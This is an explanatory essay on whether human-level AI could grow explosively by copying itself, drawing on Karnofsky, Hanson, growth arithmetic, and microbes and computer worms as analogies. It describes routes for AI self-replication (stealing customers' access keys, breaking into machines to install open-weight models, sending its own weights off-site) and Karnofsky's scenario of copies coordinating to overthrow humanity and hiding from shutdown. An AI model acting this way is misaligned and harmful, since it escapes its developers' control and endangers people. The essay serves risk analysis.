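# Could human-level AI expand explosively without superintelligence?

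## The claim and the ideas needed to state it

The idea of explosive growth without superintelligence is that AI systems with roughly human abilities, or fewer, could multiply very fast, in number or in the machinery they run, even if none of them ever became much cleverer than a person. It rests on the fact that a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run another copy without training it again. Bacteria and viruses multiply without any intelligence, and the idea's proponents see no reason why a machine that can do useful work, or break into a computer, should need genius to multiply.

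Most writing about runaway AI starts from superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an interview by Wiblin and Harris for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Robert Wiblin regretted that hardly anyone had made the argument from sheer numbers, since many people stop listening once superintelligence comes up. Companies and governments can watch for a broad rise in intelligence if the danger begins only with superintelligence, but if it begins with copying, they need to watch for a few particular skills, which might arrive much earlier.

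### Five premises

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. A system needs only certain abilities to reproduce, and great general intelligence is not among them.
2. Human-level AI has those abilities or will have them.
3. Each copy leads, on average, to more than one further copy.
4. The ceiling is high, the ceiling being the size at which growth stops because computers, energy, materials or places to run have given out.
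5. Resistance does not stop the growth in time.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical study of AI populations, divides setting up another AI system into steps: finding an opportunity, getting access, obtaining the model, software and computing power, configuring the new system, and checking that it runs. Much of this is ordinary work for a systems administrator. The paper also describes three ways an AI system could set up more systems. It could steal the access keys that customers use for a commercial model and run more systems at those customers' expense. It could break into a computer and install an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Or it could send its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control.

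*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, defines reproduction as creating a complete working replica on other machines, with its weights, application code and software environment in place and no human supervising. Crawley and Tanaka don't require an exact copy, but they count a new member of their population only if it can help add further members. Moving a file from one computer to another is therefore not reproduction. The same condition defines a replicator in general, which is anything that brings about copies of itself that can do the same.

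Experiments can test whether AI has the necessary abilities, and the results are changing quickly. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be months away from spreading across household devices on their own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). However, the tests in which models completed the whole process left out some security steps (Reuters, 2026, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*).

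Different conclusions need different premises. The two premises about abilities imply that an AI system can copy itself, but not that a population of copies would grow, because defenders might delete copies faster than the system makes them. Growth requires each copy to make more than one new copy on average. The conclusion that the population would become large enough to matter to the world also requires the high ceiling, and the conclusion that people could not contain it requires the failure of resistance. The fear of an AI takeover further assumes that the copies would work against people, which is a separate question about their goals, since a vast population of obedient copies might transform an economy without attacking anyone.

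The chain looks different when people do the copying. A company with a useful AI worker will buy more computers and start more copies, so whether the system could have copied itself unaided hardly matters. Expansion then depends on whether each copy earns enough to pay for more than one other, and on how soon the computers or the customers run out. To resist it, governments would have to restrain their own industries.

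If growth happens through machines that build machines, the claim that only certain abilities are necessary becomes much harder to defend, because the list must then include mining, refining, construction and repair. The proposal to tie safety rules to particular abilities depends on the same claim. If a short list of skills is enough for reproduction, evaluators should test for those skills. The view that a large population of human-level AIs would amount to a superintelligence requires both the high ceiling and the assumption that many ordinary minds together can do what one far better mind could do.

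### Human-level AI, superintelligence and three kinds of explosion

Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly the mental work a capable person can do at a computer, without being far better than people at everything. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses much the same test in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He describes AI that has no human body but can do anything a person working remotely could do.

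The definition is idealised, because real systems improve faster at some skills than at others. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that AI has begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. So a system could outperform the best people in some fields well before it could do every kind of desk job. AI might acquire the skills that matter for copying early, which is one reason the claim extends to AI that is below human level overall.

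The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Brundage (2015), in a review of Bostrom's book, paraphrases the definition in nearly the same terms. A machine that far surpasses people only at mathematics would not qualify, nor would one that does every office job slightly better than a good employee. But Bostrom allows for three forms of superintelligence, one of which consists of many lesser minds working together, so it is open to dispute whether a very large population of human-level AIs would count.

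Three processes go by the name of explosion, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

A population explosion is rapid growth in the number of AI copies while each copy's ability stays the same. Suppose a firm rents out 10,000 copies of an AI bookkeeper and spends the fees on computers to run more. A year later it has 80,000 copies, each as good at bookkeeping as the originals.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. If 10,000 copies of an AI researcher spend a year improving their own design, there may still be 10,000 at the end, but each can solve problems the earlier version could not. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the process as starting once AI systems can design and build more capable ones. The improvement may come from software, better chip technology or producing more chips.

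An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production driven by machines building more machines. For example, robots in one factory build a second factory and the solar panels that power it, and the two factories then build two more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why this differs from ordinary investment. Doubling the number of factories without adding workers produces much less than double the output, while doubling both roughly doubles it. If robots do the workers' jobs, factories can make more workers too.

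In practice the first two explosions are hard to separate. Research that makes AI software more efficient lets the same chips run more copies, but it also tends to produce better models. 80,000 Hours estimates that if three years of recent software progress happened in one year, 10 million digital workers would become about 270 million, doubling roughly every eleven weeks, and says the workers would also be smarter. Holding ability fixed is therefore an assumption, made to find out how much follows from numbers alone. Without superintelligence, change would probably be slower. 80,000 Hours says the other feedback loops could still transform society, but over five to twenty years instead of a few months.

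### The arithmetic of growth

A population that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. If it starts with N₀ members and doubles every T days, its size after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If 1,000 copies double in number every week, there are 2,000 after one week, 16,000 after four and about a million after ten.

Exponential growth need not be explosive. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. Growth counts as explosive when the doubling time is much shorter than people and institutions are used to handling. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every quarter of a million years when people lived by foraging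 and about every thousand years under farming, and that it now doubles every fifteen years. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly one year.

Doubling time describes a population that is already growing. To find out whether it will grow at all, one needs the reproduction number, R, familiar from the study of epidemics: the average number of working copies that one copy produces before something removes it. After n generations the population is

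N₀ × Rⁿ

Take 1,000 copies, and suppose that each generation has gone by the time the next is running.

| Reproduction number | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 590 | 349 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 | 1,611 | 2,594 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 1,024,000 |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 start out similar, but by the fiftieth generation the 0.9 population has fallen to about five copies and the 1.1 population has passed 117,000. How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. With R at 1.1, a population doubles in a little over seven generations, which is about a week if a generation lasts a day and about seven months if it lasts a month.

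The difference in ability behind those two rows can be slight. In the simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, every AI system keeps trying to add others. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of systems that one success adds, μ the fraction of existing systems lost during the time an attempt takes, and τ that time. Then

dN/dt = N × (κq − μ) / τ

and the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. A system lasts for 1/μ attempts on average, so its reproduction number is κq/μ. Now suppose that each success adds one system and that a fifth of all systems disappear in each round. The critical success rate is 20 per cent. At 18 per cent R is 0.9 and the population dwindles; at 22 per cent R is 1.1 and it grows. An evaluator who compared two models would see a gain of four percentage points, the sort of improvement that an ordinary upgrade might bring.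 Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If they raise the losses from a fifth to a quarter per round, the model with the 22 per cent success rate falls back to an R of 0.88.

These are averages, and chance has a large effect on a small population. If the number of successors varies at random around an average of 1.1, the line that starts from a single copy dies out about four times in five. A thousand escaped copies are much more likely than one to start a population that lasts.

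Numbers can matter in another way, which is the central idea of Crawley and Tanaka's paper. If systems share what they learn, a larger group may succeed where a smaller one fails, so the success rate depends on population size. In one example, with figures chosen for illustration, growth requires a 20 per cent success rate, but a group of 16 succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its previous value. That is enough for a group of more than about 463 to grow, although no member has become more capable. This is a population explosion in the strict sense, and a test on 16 systems would not have revealed it. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy and do not say that existing AI populations are near such a threshold. The model also leaves out any shortage of computers or of systems to recruit.

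Shortage always comes in the end. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, makes this its opening objection: nothing grows exponentially for ever, and bacteria stop at the edge of the dish. The standard way to add a limit is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as the population N approaches its ceiling K:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

Here T is the doubling time at the start. While the population is small, the curve is nearly exponential. It is steepest when N reaches half of K and then flattens, forming a stretched S. The reproduction number R falls towards 1 as free computers become harder to find, and at the ceiling each copy only replaces itself.

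So the objection is correct, but it settles little unless we know how high the ceiling is. Suppose 1,000 copies double every week at first. They reach half the ceiling in about ten weeks if it is one million, and in about twenty if it is one billion. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold therefore delays the flattening by only about ten weeks. Over the first five weeks the two counts stay within about 3 per cent of each other, so an observer could hardly tell from the count alone which ceiling applied. By the twelfth week there are about 0.8 million copies under the lower ceiling and 4 million under the higher one.

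The same arithmetic clarifies what "in time" means in the premise about resistance. Early in the curve, if a response takes ten doubling times to organise, the population will have grown about a thousandfold by the time the response is ready. Ten doubling times is ten weeks if copies double every week, or a decade if they double every year.

### From Good to Karnofsky

This claim departs from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, according to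 organism.earth's collection of quotations from him. In his argument, growth comes from better designs, regardless of the number of machines, and it begins with a machine that already far surpasses people.

Almost thirty years later, Robin Hanson reversed this idea. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing AI from scratch might prove extremely hard, while scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer might need little understanding of how the brain works as a whole. Such an "upload" would have human intelligence because it was a copy of a human being. It could also copy itself, and each copy would be ready for work at once. In a section headed "A Population Explosion?", he argued that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could produce new brains and bodies for them, provided that somebody paid. The main limits on their growth would be economic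 and political rather than biological.

Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy can earn enough to find life worth living, perhaps after repaying a loan for its hardware. Even a few lawyers who reason like this will keep copying themselves until the wages of contract lawyers fall close to the lowest that any one of them will accept. By then, a large share of the profession may be copies of a single person. Each extra lawyer reduces what the next can earn, and the reproduction number falls to 1 when a further copy would no longer earn enough to be worth making. Hanson still thought the physical limit on the number of uploads was very high. With tiny bodies and computers built from molecular machinery, billions of them could live and work in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling.

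Hanson expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise, but he did not predict a catastrophe. He thought that a ban in one country would only delay the change until another country went ahead. He compared an upload revolt to short people rising one night to kill all the tall ones, which is conceivable but rare among groups that live and trade together. His remedy was to integrate uploads fully into society, and in a footnote he applied the same reasoning to AI systems capable of wanting to revolt. The reasoning is less reassuring for AI systems, because they need not have the human motives and attachments that uploads would begin with.

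Karnofsky's 2022 essay takes up the case that worried Hanson least. In the usual argument, a superintelligence invents weapons and manipulates people at will, but Karnofsky does not think the danger depends on this. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with human-like skills coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could succeed. His answer depends on how many AI systems there could be. He estimates that the developer of the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it on the computers used to train it. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, which might lead to what he calls "explosive growth in the number of AIs".

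He concedes that people could try to switch off the servers, which would make things harder for the AIs. But he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe to run, for instance by recruiting human allies or hiding its activity on a company's own machines. He calls his account of how this might happen speculative, and the case for danger depends on it much more than the case for growth does.

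A year later, in the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky went further and said that one could make "the entire case for being extremely concerned about AI" on the assumption that AI never becomes smarter than a human. He immediately specified that he meant AI as capable as the most capable humans, which is well above the ordinary competence that "human-level" suggests. Copying would also tend to produce workers at that higher level, since anyone who can copy a worker at will has little reason to copy an average one.

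## What bacteria, viruses and computer worms show

Explosive expansion does not require intelligence. Bacteria and viruses cannot plan or understand anything, yet both multiply exponentially in suitable conditions, and a few kinds have killed millions of people.

Bacteria and viruses multiply explosively without intelligence, which is enough to refute a general rule that explosive growth requires it. They are much weaker evidence about AI. They multiply because they carry instructions closely fitted to their surroundings, and because those surroundings hold plenty of food or hosts. Rocks also lack intelligence, but they have no such instructions and do not multiply. The analogy therefore supports the case for explosive growth without superintelligence only to the extent that AI systems have similarly well-fitted instructions and plentiful resources.

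### Bacteria

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* weighs about a picogram, which is a million-millionth of a gram, and can divide every 20 minutes in a well-stocked laboratory. O'Farrell (2011), in *Quiescence*, a review of how cells stop dividing, works out what would follow if the food never ran out. In one day a single cell would double 72 times and become more than 4,000 tonnes of bacteria. To match the Earth, which weighs about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, it would need

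log₂(6 × 10²⁷ / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 132 doublings

and those take 44 hours. Such sums are an old habit among biologists. *Rapidity of the Multiplication of Bacteria*, a note from 1889, repeats one by Ferdinand Cohn, in which a species that divides only once an hour fills the ocean in five days.

Real cultures stop growing long before this. Cells need nutrients to divide, and according to the textbook chapter *Extremely small but incredibly active*, these would run short within a few hours. *Survival guide*, a review of how *E. coli* endures starvation, describes a culture's actual growth curve. The population barely grows at first, while the cells adjust to their new medium. It then grows exponentially, levels off and begins to die, and a remnant survives for a long time. The logistic curve leaves out the slow start and the deaths.

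The speed at which a colony can spread also limits its growth. By the third day of O'Farrell's calculation, the bacteria would fill more space than the solar system and their outer edge would be moving faster than light. Anything that spreads outwards at a limited speed fills a volume that grows, at most, with the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. So the colony can't keep up its early doubling rate, even if food is plentiful everywhere.

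The BioNumbers entry *Total bacteria biomass on Earth* puts the world's bacteria at about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, citing Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), *The biomass distribution on Earth*. One cell that doubled every 20 minutes would reach that total in about a day and a half. Life has existed for more than three billion years, so the average bacterium has had a reproduction number extremely close to 1 over the long run.

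Bacteria also divide much more slowly outside the laboratory. In *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018) estimated how many generations a species goes through in a year by dividing the number of mutations it accumulates per year in nature by the number it acquires per generation in the laboratory. They estimated that *E. coli* divides about once every 15 hours in the wild, with a wide margin of error, which is about 45 times slower than in the laboratory. A trial in which an AI system copies itself between computers that researchers have prepared for it also measures the rate of copying under good conditions, and the rate in the wild could be far lower.

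But slow growth alone gives little protection. At one doubling every 15 hours, the bacteria would still match the weight of the Earth in about twelve weeks if nothing killed them and the food lasted. Starvation and death keep bacteria from covering the planet. Slow-growing microbes can also be dangerous. The tuberculosis bacterium takes 15 to 20 hours to double, according to OpenStax's *How Microbes Grow*.

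### Viruses and borrowed machinery

A bacterium carries all the equipment it needs to turn nutrients into another bacterium. A virus carries instructions and very little else, and the cell it infects supplies the energy, raw materials and apparatus for making proteins. Bar-On, Flamholz and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) by the numbers* that the virus behind COVID-19 has just 10 genes. They calculated that if each infected person infects four others and nobody takes precautions, cases double about every three days and grow a thousandfold in a month.

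SARS-CoV-2 did its damage with almost no material. Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The total number and mass of SARS-CoV-2 virions* that a person at the peak of infection carries between 1 billion and 100 billion virus particles, weighing no more than a tenth of a milligram in total. They estimated that the particles in all infected people at one time weighed between 100 grams and 10 kilograms. Similarly, a population of AI copies could matter without occupying most of the world's computers. Its effect would depend on which computers the copies occupied and what they did there.

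Sender and colleagues found that only about one in ten thousand of the virus's particles counts as infectious in laboratory tests, but an infected cell makes between 100,000 and a million particles, so it still produces 10 to 100 infectious ones. In the terms of Crawley and Tanaka's model, a tiny chance of success per attempt is no obstacle if each attempt takes few enough resources.

Copied software is much more like a virus than a bacterium. Like a virus particle outside a cell, model weights on a disk do nothing until a computer supplies the processor, memory and electricity. Growth can be very fast because nobody has to build anything, but it stops when the suitable computers run out. A robot industry that built its own factories would be closer to a bacterium, and some writers use bacterial doubling times as a guide to how fast it could grow. Making every part itself would be slow, but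 its growth would be limited by ores and energy rather than by the supply of existing computers.

The likeness to a virus fails where AI is useful. An infected cell gains nothing from the infection, whereas a company that profits from AI copies will buy more computers to run them on, so the hosts multiply because of the replicator. *CRISPR-based herd immunity can limit phage epidemics in bacterial populations*, a study of viruses that infect bacteria, gives an idea of what growing hosts can do. In a simplified version of its model, infected cells burst at once and the bacteria multiply exponentially at a rate α. The number of viruses is then

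P(t) = P₀ × exp(c × (e^(αt) − 1))

where P₀ is the starting number and c combines how easily the viruses infect cells, how many new ones each burst releases and how many bacteria there were at the start. The exponent itself grows exponentially. After a long delay in which little seems to happen, the viruses increase faster than any fixed doubling time would allow, because each finds its next host sooner than the last generation did. This cannot continue once the viruses have caught up with the bacteria. A program that found hosts by chance would speed up in the same way while the stock of suitable computers was growing.

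### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how complicated a thing has to be before it can reproduce. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death, as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The difficulty looks logical, because a machine that builds its own copy seems to need a complete plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

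Von Neumann's solution uses a written description and three working parts:

1. A constructor reads the description and builds the machine it describes.
2. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and places the new description inside the new machine.

The description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller. It does not have to describe itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the copier duplicates it. Living cells work the same way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it without interpreting it before they divide. Von Neumann reached this design several years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953.

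He also argued that there is a threshold of complexity. Machines below it can make only things simpler than themselves, so each generation is simpler than the last. Machines above it can make things as complex as themselves or more so, and he thought that construction could then become explosive. The threshold concerns how the parts fit together, and no part of the design understands what it is doing.

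The minimum complexity needed for self-replication depends on what the surroundings provide, so there cannot be a single figure for it, and von Neumann did not give one. He warned that anyone who starts with sufficiently elaborate parts has assumed the problem away. If loose arms, motors and computers were everywhere, a very simple device could assemble a copy of itself. A virus can replicate with 10 genes because the cell it infects already contains a constructor and a copier.

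An ordinary computer does the same for software, since it will run any program and copy any file. A replicating program can therefore be tiny, and the minimum intelligence needed to copy an AI model is far below human level. The hard part is getting access to the computer. If the AI system also had to reproduce its hardware, the constructor would have to include chip factories, power stations and everything that supplies them, and the minimum would be vastly higher.

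### Two computer worms

Computer worms are the closest real case of software that multiplies without thought. Spafford (2003), in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can spread a fully working version of itself to other machines. (A computer virus, by contrast, attaches itself to another program. In the biological comparison both are like viruses, since neither brings its own hardware. Spafford warns that analogies of this kind take a lot of effort to maintain once one looks closely at the biology.)

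On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a worm on the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The US government's auditors gave a timeline in GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). The first reports came in at 9 p.m., many sites had the worm an hour later, and by early morning it had infected thousands of machines. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until the copies used up all of the machines' processing power.

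Nobody counted the infected machines. The well-known figure of 6,000 reportedly began as an estimate that the worm had reached a tenth of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and someone then applied that fraction to the whole Internet. GAO also cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users and estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Nobody measured the doubling time either, but both estimates imply roughly one doubling per hour if the worm spread over one night. Growing from one machine to 1,000 takes about 10 doublings, and growing to 6,000 takes between 12 and 13.

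That was slow enough for people to respond. By five the next morning, programmers at Berkeley had worked out initial steps to halt the worm, and by Friday evening, two days after its release, most sites had removed it.

Fifteen years later, people had no such chance against a worm called Slammer, which began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from records of Internet traffic. The 376-byte program infected at least 75,000 machines, and within ten minutes it had reached more than 90 per cent of those it could infect. The same team's preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), put the doubling time in the first minute at 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

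Like the COVID-19 virus, Slammer spread by making a huge number of attempts, nearly all of which failed. In the early phase, each copy sent about 240,000 probes a minute to random addresses, and about seven of them infected a new machine. The number of infected machines closely followed a logistic curve at first, with growth slowing as more probes reached machines that were already infected or immune. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one copy becomes 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds.

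Slammer did not keep up that pace to the end, because its copies were competing for network links that were already full. The total rate of probing peaked after about three minutes at 55 million probes a second. An unhindered copy sent about 4,000 a second, so the peak equalled the output of only about 14,000 unhindered copies. Slammer's spread was limited first by the capacity of the network and then by the number of vulnerable machines.

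Many network operators began to filter out the Slammer worm's traffic within the hour, which Moore and colleagues considered quick. Filtering relieved the congestion but protected almost no machines, because nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service.

An earlier worm, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, with a doubling time of about 37 minutes. Slammer spread more than two hundred times faster but probably reached fewer machines, so a faster worm does not necessarily infect more machines in total.

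### Where the comparison fails

Evolution had more than three billion years to fit bacteria to their surroundings, and AI has had no such preparation. The worms weaken this objection for software, because they show that a crude replicator can do very well when its environment consists of thousands of identical computers. Slammer was new and badly written. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the part that generated random addresses, which confined each copy to a fraction of the Internet. Slammer still infected nearly every machine it could, because copies with different starting points covered different parts of the Internet.

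However, a person had to write the Slammer worm, and natural selection had to adapt microbes to their surroundings. The examples therefore show that something can multiply explosively without being intelligent itself, and without more than human intelligence behind it. They do not show that explosive growth can arise without either intelligence or a very long process of trial and error.

The objection about evolution is much stronger for physical machines. A bacterium can make a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals in 20 minutes. No factory comes close to that, and it is unclear how close engineers could get. Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* observes that deep disagreements about AI often depend on questions such as how easy it is to improve on bacteria.

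Worms also seem less alarming than microbes because a fixed program can exploit only the flaws its author chose. Once administrators patch those flaws, the worm cannot find others and its reproduction number falls to zero. This is how the Morris worm ended. But a patch reduces the number of vulnerable machines only if people install it. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited by the summer before the outbreak, and tens of thousands of machines still lacked it.

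A capable AI system would not have the worm's handicap. Bacteria and viruses adapt through random changes that their descendants inherit. Bar-On and colleagues give figures for a coronavirus that imply about one copying error for every million letters of its genome, so roughly one new genome in thirty contains a change, and most changes are of no use. An improvement then spreads only as the descendants of the virus that carries it outbreed the rest. An AI system that fails to enter a computer can consider why, try something else a minute later and pass the answer to its other copies. AI-driven worms, which researchers have begun to test, would work this way. Each flaw that such a worm found would give it a new set of machines and a new S-shaped curve, and a series of these curves could look like uninterrupted growth.

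This makes AI a more worrying replicator than Slammer, but it also makes the argument depend on intelligence, which it was supposed to do without. Microbes and worms show that mindless things can expand very fast where hosts are plentiful and poorly defended, but not that they can keep expanding while intelligent defenders change the conditions. If AI copies could do that, it would be because they can solve problems, and the question would be how much problem-solving ability they need. Human burglars and hackers find new ways in without being geniuses, which suggests that superintelligence isn't required, but this evidence comes from people rather than bacteria.

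Copies of one model are also identical, unlike the members of most natural populations, so a trick that detects or disables one copy may work on all of them. The Slammer worm was easy to filter because every copy looked the same.

Hardware is the difference that most favours the sceptic. Slammer fitted into a single small packet of data and ran unnoticed on whatever server received it until its traffic revealed it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI model takes up 100 gigabytes. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, an infected machine could in principle send more than 30,000 copies of Slammer every second, while sending the model once would take over two hours. A program of that size could not double its number of copies in seconds, but at two hours per doubling, one copy would still become a million in less than two days if hosts were available.

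Almost any vulnerable server could run the Slammer worm, but a large model needs a lot of memory and specialised chips, which are expensive and which their owners have good reason to watch. A small model can run on many more machines, which raises the limit on how far it could spread, but it is less able to break into them. Anthropic's warning about household devices is in effect a forecast that models small enough to run on those devices will soon be capable enough to spread.

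### The objection that all growth levels off

Every replicator described so far stopped growing, and some critics take this as a reason not to worry about AI. In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, Christoph Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, accepts that what matters is when growth will level off, and gives five reasons to expect this soon: chips are improving more slowly, algorithms can become only so efficient, good training data is running out, real-world experiments take time, and much of the world is unpredictable. He concludes that AI will probably stop improving at about the ability of an extremely intelligent person who could remember everything humanity knows.

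In a comment below the essay, Thomas Larsen agrees that growth will follow an S-shaped curve but expects it to "top out at far stronger than human level". He points out that brain cells fire at most about a hundred times a second and that a human head has to fit through the birth canal, so there is little reason to think that people are near the limit of intelligence. In his forecast, Hartmann doubted that AI could get far beyond existing knowledge by reasoning, but AI systems have since proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades.

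Both men, however, are arguing about how able a single AI system could become. Hartmann's ceiling, a very intelligent person with a perfect memory, is above the human-level AI that the claim assumes, so a population explosion would still be possible if he is right. Of his five limits, only the one on chips directly restricts the number of copies. He briefly considers copying as a way for AI to learn faster, but replies that it would take a lot of resources and that each copy would still have to wait for events in the real world. That wait would limit what the copies could discover, but not how many there could be. Hartmann says that human-level systems carry risks, though he thinks them much smaller and easier to control than those of superintelligence.

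The worms and microbes are the best reply to the general objection that growth levels off. Slammer's spread leveled off, as the logistic curve predicts, but only after the worm had infected almost everything it could. Knowing that the curve would flatten didn't help anyone with a vulnerable server. The examples differ enormously in how large the population could grow and how soon it reached that limit.

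| Replicator | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | What stopped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, laboratory | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | Lack of nutrients, within hours |
| *E. coli*, wild | About 15 hours per division | About 6 days, if no cells died | Starvation and death |
| COVID-19 virus, no precautions | About 3 days | About a month | Precautions and immunity |
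| Morris worm | Perhaps an hour | Perhaps 10 hours | Repairs, within two days |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | About 6 hours | Shortage of vulnerable machines |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | Full networks, then shortage of vulnerable machines |

The virus was by far the slowest of these to multiply, but it did by far the most harm because it could infect a large part of humanity. Slammer was the fastest, but it could infect only computers running one kind of database software. For AI copies, the limit is the number of computers that can run the model, including any that people or the copies themselves add while the population is growing.

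## How many copies of a human-level AI could run

Holden Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies could run starts with the computers a developer would need to create the first human-level system. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. In his Cold Takes essay, he compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. When training ends, the developer therefore has enough hardware to run many copies of the new system.

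The gap arises because a language model is trained on a large part of the text online, whereas a copy in use handles only what it reads and writes itself. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, and running the model takes about two. So whatever the model's size, the computation used to train it on 30 trillion tokens would be enough for it to produce about 90 trillion, far more than anyone would want from a single worker.

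### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of future AI by comparison with the human brain and other products of biology. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, as a single system. If training it takes F operations, running one copy takes c operations per second, and a year has s seconds, then

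copies running for a year = F / (c × s)

He set F at 10³⁰ and c at 10¹⁴. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

or about 320 million copies. Karnofsky's footnote gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time and rounds this to 300 million years' worth. That fits the essay's "several hundred million copies", and also its statement that they would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

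A copy can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so counting each copy as one worker, if anything, understates the available labor. The 320 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees. That number of copies also assumes the training compute is spread over a year, which is only a convenient choice. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same machines could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once, and could keep running them afterward.

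The inputs to this calculation are very uncertain. Karnofsky says that 10³⁰ operations is about ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available for training in 2036, and that 10¹⁴ operations per second is about a tenth of its central estimate for running a copy. Dividing the first by ten and multiplying the second by ten lowers the result to 3 million copies. He adds that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give a higher figure than his, but human-level AI would then arrive later.

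The computation needed to run one copy is the harder of the two to estimate, because no human-level AI exists to measure. The human brain is the usual stand-in, but estimates of its computation differ by a factor of a million or more. If each copy needed 10²⁰ operations per second, Karnofsky's hardware would run about 320 copies instead of 320 million.

A weaker objection is that a developer might have spent its whole budget on training and have nothing left for running copies. If the system could do a capable person's work, investors would probably invest as much again, and a developer that owned its chips would need to pay only for electricity and upkeep.

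### The estimate with figures from 2025 and 2026

Existing models are a better guide than the brain to how much computation a human-level AI would need to run, because engineers can count the operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Karnofsky assumes a run 2,000 times larger, at 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run of the size Karnofsky assumes would come a little under five years after Grok 4, around 2030.

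Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that running GPT-5 takes between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token. They assumed that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight a second. A copy of GPT-5 working at this pace would need between 0.8 trillion and 5 trillion operations per second, 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky allowed. The amount of computation used to train Grok 4 could run between 3 million and 19 million such copies for a year.

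But a model may need many more tokens than a person for the same task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how well models do on software tasks that take people a known time. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, while by the estimate above a person uses only 30,000 in that time. To keep up with a human programmer, a copy would have to produce 28 to 280 tokens a second. At the top of both ranges, this takes 170 trillion operations per second, which is more than Karnofsky assumed.

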